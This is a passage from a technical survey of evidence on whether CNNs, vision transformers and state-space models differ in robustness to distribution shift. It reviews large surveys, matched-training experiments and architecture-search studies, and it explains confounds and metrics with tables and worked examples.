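The surveys support two different answers about architecture, depending on whether robustness means OOD accuracy or effective robustness. In the example, an architecture that raises ID accuracy from 90% to 95% also raises OOD accuracy by six points, but its effective robustness is still zero. Based on their survey, Miller and colleagues suggest that changing the architecture may not affect the gap between ID and OOD accuracy beyond the change that comes with higher ID accuracy, whereas better pre-training data sometimes does.

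The proof applies only to linear classifiers, although some nonlinear ones followed the same line in simulations. It also assumes that the classifier contains no information about the direction of the shift. Pre-training on other data could supply such information, which may explain why pre-trained models followed a different line from the rest on wildlife photographs. On satellite images, however, they stayed on the common line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with unfamiliar camera positions but not with images all taken from overhead.

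### Shifts without a common line

In the same survey, Miller and colleagues found shifts with no precise trend between ID and OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides whose test slides come from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds don't fully explain it. Architecture may therefore matter on this shift, but the training recipe also matters, because strong augmentation greatly reduced the variation.

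Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted images, giving an R² of 0.44. The mathematical model helps to explain why. It predicts a common line only if the shift leaves the pattern of variation among pixels unchanged apart from its scale, and Gaussian noise changes that pattern. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, the R² rose to 0.93.

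In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate line to each of three CNN architectures trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet18 has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, while VGG16 and Conv8 do not. The researchers pruned the networks by several methods, removing 50% to 95% of their weights, to obtain a range of accuracies for each architecture. The three architectures shared a line on only some corruptions. Without augmentation, VGG16 and Conv8 had higher effective robustness than ResNet18 on several corruptions that affect fine detail. With augmentation, the architectures differed less. This fits the prediction that architectures differ less when the training data is closer to the test data, though the experiment covers only three CNNs and small images.

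Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested how common the line is. They took nine architectures with public weights pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on 36 data sets, varying the augmentation, the amount of data and whether all layers or only the last could change. This produced more than 31,000 networks, which they tested on 172 pairs of ID and OOD data. They describe four patterns:

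- ID and OOD accuracy rose together, for example from clip art to sketches.
- Models had nearly equal ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, as from sketches to photographs.
- All models failed on the shifted data whatever their ID accuracy, as from infographics to quick drawings.
- The two accuracies had no clear relation, as between two wildlife cameras.

A clean linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy was therefore only one of several patterns. On average across tasks, though, ID error was the best predictor of OOD error among the measures that need only ID data. Accuracy on another shifted data set predicted OOD error even better.

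Wenzel and colleagues found that among models with nearly equal ID accuracy, the ranking on shifted data varied largely at random from one pair of ID and shifted data sets to the next. This is evidence against a generally superior architecture, which would come out ahead on every pair. An architecture could still suit one particular shift, as the theory of built-in structure predicts.

Their average error rates do differ by architecture. The mixers in this table are networks that combine information from different patches without convolution or self-attention:

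| Model | Type | ID error | OOD error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Transformer | 10.1% | 36.4% | 26.3 points |
| Swin | Transformer | 11.1% | 37.1% | 26.0 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 12.4% | 38.4% | 25.9 |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 12.4% | 40.6% | 28.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | CNN | 12.9% | 40.7% | 27.7 |
| ResMLP | Mixer | 13.4% | 41.3% | 27.9 |
| gMLP | Mixer | 14.0% | 41.3% | 27.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | Mixer | 14.2% | 42.5% | 28.2 |
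| DenseNet169 | CNN | 14.5% | 44.3% | 29.8 |

Apart from ties, the models rank the same by ID error as by OOD error. DeiT's OOD error is 7.9 points lower than DenseNet169's, a large difference for someone choosing a model, but its ID error is also 4.4 points lower. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that architecture can make a difference and call for more research on it.

### What the most robust models had in common

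Another approach is to start with the most robust models and look for what they share. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) examined more than 200 image classifiers. They called a model robust if it had at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted images. Three models met this standard for natural shifts, and none met it for artificial ones.

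The three were CLIP's large version, ALIGN and BASIC, which all learned to match images with their captions from between 400 million and 6.6 billion examples. CLIP and BASIC process images with ViTs, but ALIGN uses EfficientNet, a CNN, so self-attention was not necessary for robustness. Neither type of network was sufficient for it, either. ALIGN kept 98% of its ImageNet accuracy, while an EfficientNet trained on 300 million images without captions kept 81%. CLIP's large ViT kept 94%, while a large ViT trained without captions kept 66%.

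Larger models did seem to keep more of their accuracy. With the same 400 million examples, CLIP's smaller ViT kept 77% and its ResNet-50 kept 71%, both less than the large ViT. But the large ViT also had higher ID accuracy than the smaller one (75.5% against 63.3%), and the share of accuracy a model keeps, like the ratio Ponnock used, can rise without any gain in effective robustness. Feuer and colleagues did not measure effective robustness, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the large model's advantage would remain at equal ID accuracy.

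Feuer and colleagues list four properties of the robust models: training on images with captions, very large data sets, a large network and long enough training. Only three models passed their test, and all three had all four properties, so the survey cannot show how much each one contributed.

### Models that get better on familiar data and worse on shifted data

Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, and they advised practitioners to focus on ID accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this does happen, and argued that earlier surveys had missed it because of how they chose their models.

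Their main experiment used Camelyon17 and a single architecture, the CNN DenseNet-121. They took ten copies trained with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every copy, the retrained models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The range of ID accuracy was narrow, so they also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These models covered a wider range, which made the inverse relationship obvious. In some copies, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

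Teney and colleagues then plotted only the models with ten passes of ordinary training, with all ten copies on one graph. The reversal disappeared, and the points formed the vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Pooling models that differ in overall accuracy, or testing every model at the same point in training, can hide a trend within each model.

Teney and colleagues proved that a spurious feature can produce the reversal in linear regression. Adding a feature whose link with the label changes enough after the shift lowers ID error and raises OOD error. They also found inverse trends on four of five further data sets without the special penalty. One was Waterbirds, in which the background of a picture can lead a model to misclassify the bird. The results do not show how common such reversals are in practice, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate.

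The finding also affects comparisons of architectures, because researchers who keep only the version of each network with the highest ID accuracy cannot discover an architecture whose advantage under shift comes with some loss of ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues raise this objection to a 2022 study by Angarano and colleagues, which found that modern architectures improved OOD accuracy more than specialised training algorithms did. Wenzel and colleagues also used ID data to choose the augmentation for the models in their comparison of architectures.

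### Test sets that hide the failures

The linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar and shifted data may also reflect the choice of test set. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. When these conditions hold, the linear relationship disappears. They found that most of the leading test sets still show it, which suggests that these sets do not test for reliance on spurious features. To build better test sets, they recommend looking for events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

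The surveys may have compared architectures mostly on shifts that a model can handle by learning the original task better. If so, a CNN and a ViT could fall on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy and still differ in how much they rely on background water to recognize a sea turtle.

Average accuracy on a shifted test set can obscure groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tend to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds to thousands of models for each of several tasks, varying architecture, pre-training and other settings, then searched each shifted test set for such examples. On chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over the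 whole test set but −0.60 over 55,000 selected images, or 77% of the set. On photographs from a new wildlife camera, the correlation was 0.89 over the whole set but −0.77 over about 1,000 selected pictures, or 16%.

Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on most examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model has 80% ID accuracy and another has 90%. On three quarters of the shifted test, the first model scores 60% and the second 58%. On the remaining quarter, the first scores 40% and the second 80%. Overall OOD accuracy is then 55% for the first model and 63.5% for the second, so a survey of overall accuracy would show only the improvement.

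A search for examples with a negative correlation might succeed by chance, so the researchers measured the final correlations on models that they had not used in the search. Random selections of the same size kept the positive trend, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the selected images were not simply the hardest. Some also shared recognisable features. The selected wildlife camera images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded images looked more like the training data. In the PACS drawings, however, the largest clearly reversed group contained only 6% of the images. The selection uses the models' errors, so it shows where the trend reverses but does not by itself identify the spurious feature responsible.

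### Why a survey cannot isolate architecture

In the comparison by Wenzel and colleagues, ViT-B and ResNet50 both have an average ID error of 12.4%, but the ViT's OOD error is 2.2 points lower, with a standard error of 0.8 points on each average. The ViT was also pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and extra data is what most often lifted models above the line in the survey by Taori and colleagues. The 2.2-point difference could therefore come from self-attention, the extra images or both.

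Wenzel and colleagues warn that this problem affects their whole comparison. They fine-tuned every network the same way, but the public weights came from pre-training with different optimisers, learning-rate schedules, augmentations and sometimes data sets, and the effects of these differences can persist through fine-tuning. DeiT and Swin had lower errors than ViT-B despite less pre-training data, which suggests that the amount of data was not the only factor. The comparison does not show whether architecture or training method made the difference.

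This confounding weakens some conclusions more than others. When models with many architectures and recipes all fall close to one line, as on ImageNet-V2, neither architecture nor recipe can have had much effect on robustness at equal ID accuracy, unless their effects happened to cancel. This is fairly strong evidence that architecture does not play a large role on that shift. When a model lies above the line, or two architectures follow separate lines, a survey cannot show which difference between the models was responsible. The uncertainty is therefore greatest on shifts like Camelyon17, where models with equal ID accuracy differ most in accuracy on shifted data.

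Wenzel and colleagues point out that different architectures usually need their own pre-training procedures, so architecture and pre-training tend to change together. Adding more released models would not remove this problem, and Wenzel and colleagues call for experiments designed to measure the robustness of the architecture itself.

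## Convolutional networks, transformers and state-space models under matched training

To separate the effects of architecture and training, researchers have trained different architectures on the same images, with recipes as similar as they could make them. Most of these experiments compare CNNs with ViTs. Researchers added state-space models to the comparison in 2024.

### How each family processes an image

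All three families turn an image into a grid of feature vectors and then combine information from different positions in the grid, but they differ in how far apart those positions can be in a single layer. A classic CNN such as ResNet-50 begins with overlapping filters that shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height. Its later filters cover at most 3 × 3 neighbouring positions, so information from opposite corners of the image is combined only after many layers. A ViT, whose patches are typically 16 pixels wide, relates every patch to every other in each layer. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches, so large images need much more computation.

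A state-space model reads the patches one after another and keeps a running summary of what it has read. In the basic version, the summary h and the output y change with each new patch x as follows:

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ and yₜ = C·hₜ

The matrix A controls how much of the old summary is kept, B how much of the new patch enters, and C what the layer outputs. Mamba, which began as a language model, adjusts this process to the input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) describes how VMamba adapts Mamba to images. The network scans the patches along four paths (left to right, right to left, top to bottom and bottom to top), so each patch can receive information from every side. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches.

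Some networks mix these designs. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to windows, which shift from layer to layer. ConvNeXt is a CNN that uses many design choices from transformers but not attention.

### Equal size and equal clean accuracy

Some early studies that favoured transformers compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) with ViT-B (about 86 million). In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that the training data, number of epochs (passes through the data) and augmentation also differed. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, repeats the criticism.

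Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT with about 22 million parameters. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and the two reached almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. DeiT-S did clearly better on shifted images, but its training recipe included much stronger augmentation. They therefore trained ResNet-50 with the complete DeiT recipe, then changed one component at a time to look for a better one.

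| Model and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Corruption error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual CNN recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, tuned recipe | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
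| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |

The tuned recipe kept the CNN's usual optimiser and lowered the learning rate gradually. It also added the augmentations RandAug, which distorts images at random, and MixUp, which blends pairs of images. DeiT-S still outperformed the CNN on all three shifted test sets. Bai and colleagues concluded that the training recipe was not the main cause of the gap and credited "self-attention-like architectures".

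By their figures, the recipe matters more than that conclusion suggests. Tuning closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two test sets. ImageNet-A was also an unfavourable test for ResNet-50, because it consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. The tuned ResNet-50 was 1.1 points less accurate than DeiT-S on ordinary photographs, which may account for a little of the remaining gap.

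Bai and colleagues also tried to transfer the robustness through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S matched its teacher on ordinary photographs but scored 7 points lower on ImageNet-A. With the roles reversed, the DeiT-S student beat its ResNet-50 teacher by 6.4 points. The student's architecture affected the outcome more than the teacher did, which fits the underdetermination argument. The test somewhat favoured DeiT-S, though, because both students used the DeiT training recipe, whose optimiser suits ResNet-50 poorly.

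The gap was smaller in an experiment with longer training. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S reached 79.9% on ImageNet, so Bai and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, which had similar accuracy (80.2%) but has twice as many parameters. DeiT-S led by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A (19.2% against 17.6%) and had a lower corruption error (42.8 against 45.8). In a larger pair, DeiT-B led ResNet-200 by 4.1 points on ImageNet-A.

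In one of their tests, augmentation accounted for the whole 28-point difference in accuracy between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. An attacker pasted textured patches onto the images to fool the networks, and DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy while ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. The DeiT recipe included CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, and the usual CNN recipe did not. Trained with CutMix and RandAug, ResNet-50 reached 52.4%.

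### A CNN that overtakes the transformer

A transformer differs from ResNet-50 in more than attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), Wang, Bai and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, asked which of the other differences mattered. They trained all their smaller models with the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe. They began with four ResNet variants that need about as much computation as DeiT-S and use depth-wise convolution, in which each filter processes a single feature channel. They then made three changes to these models.

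- They replaced the overlapping filters at the start of the network with separate patches, as in a ViT.
- They enlarged the later filters from 3 × 3 positions to as many as 13 × 13. Robustness generally improved with filter size, but the gains levelled off.
- They cut the activation layers (which apply a non-linear function) and the normalisation layers (which rescale the features) from three of each per block to one of each.

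Here are the results for one of the four variants:

| Model | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | Corruption error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| CNN before the changes | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| CNN with 16-pixel patches | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3 | 44.8% | 32.0% |
| CNN with all three changes | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% | 33.0% |

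Even before the changes, this CNN performed about as well as DeiT-S on renditions and sketches. At equal clean accuracy, the transformer did better only on repainted and corrupted images. With all three changes, each of the four variants beat DeiT-S on every shifted test set in the table, and the best variant scored 48.7% on ImageNet-R.

These CNNs contain no attention, so attention is not necessary for this level of robustness. The results still support an effect of architecture. With the same data, objective and recipe, the CNN's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 4.6 points, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. The large surveys rarely found such a gain in effective robustness when only the architecture changed. Those surveys found their tightest trends on newly collected photographs such as ImageNet-V2, whereas Wang and colleagues tested renditions, sketches, repainted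 pictures and corruptions.

Patch size is the clearest example. In all four variants, 16-pixel patches lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.2 to 2.1 points but improved results on every shifted test set. Four-pixel patches did not help consistently. A researcher who chose designs by ImageNet accuracy alone would have rejected the larger patches, which is the risk Teney and colleagues described. Some other design choices raised or lowered both kinds of accuracy together. In one variant, keeping only the activation layer after the first convolution cut ImageNet accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%, while keeping only the one after the second raised it to 80.1%.

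Wang and colleagues chose among many designs using the same shifted test sets as in their final comparison, which may overstate the chosen designs' robustness. They also left out ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 had done worst. For their larger models, they switched the CNNs to ConvNeXt's training recipe, so the CNNs' lead over DeiT-B is weaker evidence about architecture.

They also repeated the distillation test, with DeiT-S as the teacher. The unmodified CNN in the table scored 40.9% on ImageNet-R, and the modified one scored 46.5%, well above the teacher's 41.9%. Distillation added little to either CNN's score. The modified one had already reached 45.9% without a teacher.

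### What attention maps and shortcuts reveal

Ponnock's experiments suggest that robustness depends more on the features a network has learned than on where it attends, though they cover only one small ViT and 100 classes. The student ViTs copied their robust teacher's attention maps almost perfectly, with an average divergence of 0.017, compared with 1.65 for ViTs that had started from the teacher's own weights, but the students were no more robust. Ponnock then trained further students with a penalty that made different patches attend to different places, which changed the attention maps substantially but had no detectable effect on robustness.

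*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tests the claim that ViTs avoid shortcuts because they can take in the whole image at once. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The researchers then randomised one half at a time. ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and BiT (a family of large ResNets) stayed between 95.7% and 100% accurate when the photographs were random, but fell to between 48% and 53%, close to guessing, when the digits were. All four had learned the digit and ignored the photograph, so the type of layer made almost no difference to which rule the network learned in this test.

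On more natural images the differences were modest, and neither family was consistently more robust. Pinto and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of photographs with backgrounds from either the same class or a different one. Accuracy was lower with different-class backgrounds, by 2.9 to 3.6 points for ConvNeXt models and 4.0 to 4.5 points for ViTs and Swins. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a large ViT chose the shape most often (47%), but Swin models did so less often than ConvNeXts of the same size class.

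### State-space models

Malik and colleagues compared released versions of VMamba, ConvNeXt and Swin. The base-size VMamba and ConvNeXt are easy to compare because they have the same accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Test | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.8% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Average of four shifted test sets | 41.7% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| Corruption error (lower is better) | 56.9 | 65.0 | 53.8 |
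| Backgrounds with texture chosen to confuse | 80.4% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| 90% of patches removed | 33.7% | 53.5% | 41.6% |

VMamba had the lowest corruption error, ConvNeXt performed best on confusing backgrounds, and Swin was far ahead when most of the image was missing. A plain ViT-B scored only 19.7% with 90% of the patches removed, despite having more pre-training data, so the two transformers, Swin and ViT-B, differed more on this test than VMamba and ConvNeXt did. These results fit the expectation that an architecture helps with some shifts and not others. However, the networks were not trained together for the comparison, so differences in training recipe may have contributed.

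VMamba's lead over transformers also depends on model size. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that the smallest VMamba beat transformers by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, while the base-size versions were about one point ahead or fell behind. On ImageNet-R, VMamba led at every size.

### Graded shifts and the weight of the recipe

Most of these test sets apply a shift either fully or not at all. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to vary the strength of a shift while keeping the scene much the same. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, they trained a small add-on to the generator and gradually increased its strength, for example to cover a dog in more and more snow. Eight of the shifts change the style, for example to a cartoon, tattoo or sculpture, and six add weather or dirty air.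 After filtering out pictures that no longer showed the right object, they had about 192,000 images at six levels of shift, including no shift. People checked 300 of these images and rejected 1%.

The main score is the relative corruption error, which subtracts a model's error rate without the shift before dividing by AlexNet's figure. Dünkel and colleagues average it over the 14 shifts, and lower is better. The architectures in this table have broadly similar numbers of parameters, and all the models learned from standard ImageNet:

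| Model | Family | Relative error | Accuracy, no shift | Accuracy, strongest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space model | 0.574 | 91% | 80% |
| DeiT3-B | Transformer | 0.610 | 91% | 79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 0.686 | 93% | 79% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 0.790 | 89% | 73% |
| ViT-B, older recipe | Transformer | 0.926 | 87% | 69% |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that visual state-space models are more robust than transformers and CNNs. But the largest gap between adjacent models in the ranking reflects the difference between old and new training more than the difference between families. DeiT3-B and the older ViT-B have essentially the same architecture, yet their scores differ by 0.316. By comparison, VMamba differs from ConvNeXt-B by 0.112 and from ResNet-152 by 0.216. The same ViT-B design trained with the original 2021 DeiT recipe scores 0.746, about halfway between the two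 transformers in the table.

Changing the objective had a similar effect. Dünkel and colleagues tested three ViT-Bs that were trained first on ImageNet pictures without labels (self-supervised pre-training) and then with the labels. One was pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures (MAE, 0.732), and the other two to produce similar features for altered copies of the same picture (MoCo v3, 0.669, and DINO, 0.636, though the paper's supplement gives 0.676 for DINO). All three did much better than the older supervised ViT-B (0.926). Supervised pre-training on a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes gave 0.722, so changing the objective on the smaller data set could match or beat adding labelled data.

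Part of these gains reflects better general performance. The older ViT-B has 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 83.7% for both DeiT3-B and MAE. The recipe therefore greatly affected raw accuracy under shift, but the scores do not show how much of its effect would remain at equal in-distribution accuracy.

The order of the top three also changes with the measure. ConvNeXt-B is the most accurate without a shift and about as accurate as the others under the strongest shift, so the subtraction counts against it. Without the subtraction, ConvNeXt-B has the lowest error of the three (0.359, against 0.371 for VMamba and 0.396 for DeiT3-B). It also overtakes DeiT3-B when Dünkel and colleagues correct for the trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Even a smaller ConvNeXt scores 0.609 on the relative measure, the same as DeiT3-B.

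Rankings also changed with the kind and strength of the shift. On painting-style pictures, the older ViT-B beat the other models when the shift was weak but did worse than them when it was strong. The ranking on cartoons was the same at every level. Errors rose gradually as snow increased, whereas many models failed on cartoons at about the same level, perhaps because they began to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

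### A larger gap in driving

Modern architectures perform similarly on most of these image tests, but the gaps can be larger elsewhere. In the driving study *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, a ViT led a CNN by about 17 points, although both learned from the same 14 drives in the countryside on dry summer days. The researchers then varied the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users, changing up to three at once.

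| Changes from the training conditions | CNN | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| Two | 40.7% | 56.3% |
| Three | 39.2% | 49.4% |

The CNN lost most of its performance at the first change, while the ViT declined more slowly. Both succeeded every time under the training conditions, so the gap looks like effective robustness. But since neither could score above 100%, the ViT may also have driven better under the training conditions without the test showing it.

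Architecture had more effect here than moderate changes to the training data. For a ViT trained in summer, raising the number of drives from 5 to 14 increased average success from 52.4% to 57.2%. With five drives, training in spring instead of summer lowered average success from 52.4% to 45.4%. Both differences are well below the 17-point gap between the ViT and the CNN. However, the average can hide large effects of the data. After a single change of conditions, a ViT trained in winter snow succeeded 98.0% of the time and one trained in summer 65.5%, although they faced different sets of changes because their starting conditions differed. Features from large pre-trained models had a still greater effect, keeping success between 85% and 90% even after three changes.

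The ViT took about 2.4 times as long as the CNN per decision, so the networks were not matched in computation. They also shared a learning rate and other settings, which the researchers do not report tuning for each network.

### What counts as a matched recipe

Training different networks with the same recipe may not isolate the effect of architecture, because a recipe can suit one network and hold another back. When Bai and colleagues switched ResNet-50 to AdamW, the optimiser that DeiT uses, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.4% and its corruption error rose from 56.9 to 59.3. Transformers also perform worse with CNN recipes. In adversarial training, using the CNN's optimiser and weaker augmentation lowered DeiT-S's accuracy on ordinary images by 6.6 points.

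Pinto and colleagues object to forcing a common recipe on different architectures. They point out that Bai and colleagues cut DeiT's usual training from 300 epochs to 100 and removed some of its regularisation, which made the transformer much weaker than it could have been. In their own comparison, Pinto and colleagues kept the recipe each model's developers had chosen, and nearly all the models had the same pre-training data. ConvNeXt-L scored 64.6% on ImageNet-R and 58.2% on ImageNet-A, while Swin-L scored 64.2% and 59.5%. They found no clear winner across their tests.

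That comparison is useful for choosing a model, because it shows each candidate at its best. It is weaker evidence about architecture, since one family's developers may have put more work into their recipe. A common recipe may suit one family better than another, and which family it favours affects how much one can conclude. Wang and colleagues' small CNNs beat DeiT-S with a recipe designed for transformers, so any bias in the recipe probably worked against the CNNs. In the driving study, where the ViT led, there is no similar reason to think the recipe put the winner at a disadvantage.

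When researchers tune a training recipe for each architecture, the measured robustness gap can depend on how they choose the best recipe. Bai and colleagues chose their ResNet-50 recipe for its results on shifted images, although it gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the augmentation settings they reported. Had they chosen by ImageNet accuracy, they would have used no extra augmentation, and the gap to DeiT-S on ImageNet-A would have been 8.9 points instead of 5.9.

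Models trained for the same length of time may not reach the same stage of training. Ponnock applied one stopping rule to three runs that differed only in their random seed, and they stopped at epochs ranging from 145 to 290. If two architectures learn at different speeds, a fixed schedule may end before one of them has developed its robustness.

Model size is hard to match too. Pinto and colleagues describe two large ViTs with about 305 million parameters each, one of which needs four times as much computation as the other because it cuts the image into smaller patches. Scores also depend on how the test images are prepared. With a different preprocessing pipeline, their smallest BiT scored 26.9% on ImageNet-A instead of 11.0%, a larger change than the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S.

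A fairer experiment would try the same number of training recipes for each architecture, choose among them by a rule fixed in advance, and report every result. It would still not give a single figure for the share of robustness due to architecture, because the same augmentation or optimiser helps one network and harms another. The size of an architecture's advantage therefore depends on which recipes researchers test.

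## Depth, width and other dimensions: evidence from thousands of architectures

Comparisons between named networks such as ResNet-50 and DeiT-S involve few models, and those models differ in many ways. To find out whether depth or width matters, researchers need many networks that vary in only a few dimensions and are trained with the same data, objective and recipe. They can get such networks from neural architecture search, in which a program searches a large set of possible designs (the search space) for one that performs well.

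### Many networks from one training run

Training every design separately would take too much computation, so many searches train a supernet, a single large network that contains the smaller designs as parts. In *AutoFormer*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) built three supernets for ViTs. The designs differ in number of layers, number of attention heads, embedding dimension and MLP ratio. The embedding dimension is the length of the vector that represents each patch, and is the main measure of a ViT's width. The MLP ratio sets the width of the fully connected step after attention.

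At each training step, the program picks one design at random and updates only that design's weights. Narrow layers use a subset of the widest layer's weights, so training one design also trains parts of the others. After training, researchers can extract any design from the supernet with its trained weights. The three supernets together contain more than 10¹⁶ designs.

A network cut out of a supernet may perform differently from the same design trained alone. Chen and colleagues compared the two for the best design from each of three supernets. With inherited weights, the designs scored 74.7%, 81.7% and 82.4% on ImageNet, and after separate training they scored 74.9%, 81.7% and 82.6%. Under an older form of weight sharing, which gave layers of different sizes separate weights, one design scored 71.5% with inherited weights and 80.4% after separate training. The close scores under the newer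 method cover only three designs and ordinary photographs, so inherited weights may still misstate accuracy on shifted images.

### 3,000 vision transformers under eight shifts

Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, drew 1,000 random designs from each of these supernets. They called the collection OoD-ViT-NAS and first presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Only architecture varies within each group of 1,000. The last two columns give the distance between the best and worst network, with the OOD figure averaged over the shifts:

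| Search space | Parameters | Embedding dimension | Layers | ID spread | OOD spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4–9 million | 192–240 | 12–14 | 1.06 points | 3.81 points |
| Small | 14–34 million | 320–448 | 12–14 | 2.25 | 4.86 |
| Base | 42–75 million | 528–624 | 14–16 | 0.56 | 2.74 |

Five of the eight shifted test sets were ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. The other three were ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of slightly altered photographs; ImageNet-D, which contains difficult pictures from an image generator, with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials; and ImageNet-O, which tests whether a network can detect unfamiliar images and so uses its own score instead of accuracy. The largest spread on any one shift was 11.85 points. On ImageNet-C, the spread generally widened as the corruptions became more severe.

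To see which dimensions went with higher OOD accuracy, Ho and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It compares two rankings by checking, for every pair of models, whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

Suppose models A, B, C and D have 12, 13, 14 and 15 layers and OOD accuracies of 40%, 44%, 42% and 46%. The deeper model is more accurate in five of the six pairs, the exception being B and C, so τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

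Embedding dimension generally had the highest correlation with OOD accuracy. The correlation was only 0.19 for depth, 0.09 for MLP ratio and 0.07 for number of heads. In the small search space, most networks with an embedding dimension of 320 fell into a separate, less accurate group. When Ho and colleagues varied embedding dimension in that space and held the other dimensions nearly constant, its correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.65.

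They also tested seven formulas that other researchers had designed to find good or robust architectures without training them. Each formula scores a network at its starting weights or in the first training step. None predicted OOD accuracy as well, on average, as simply counting parameters, which had a τ of 0.36. At that value, the larger of two networks is the more accurate one about 68% of the time. The table compares parameter count with DSS, the best of the seven on average:

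| Test set | τ with parameter count | τ with DSS |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet-P | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet-D | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Parameter count won by a small margin, and on ImageNet-A it came slightly behind two of the formulas. Nothing predicted the results on ImageNet-D.

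### How much of the spread comes from architecture

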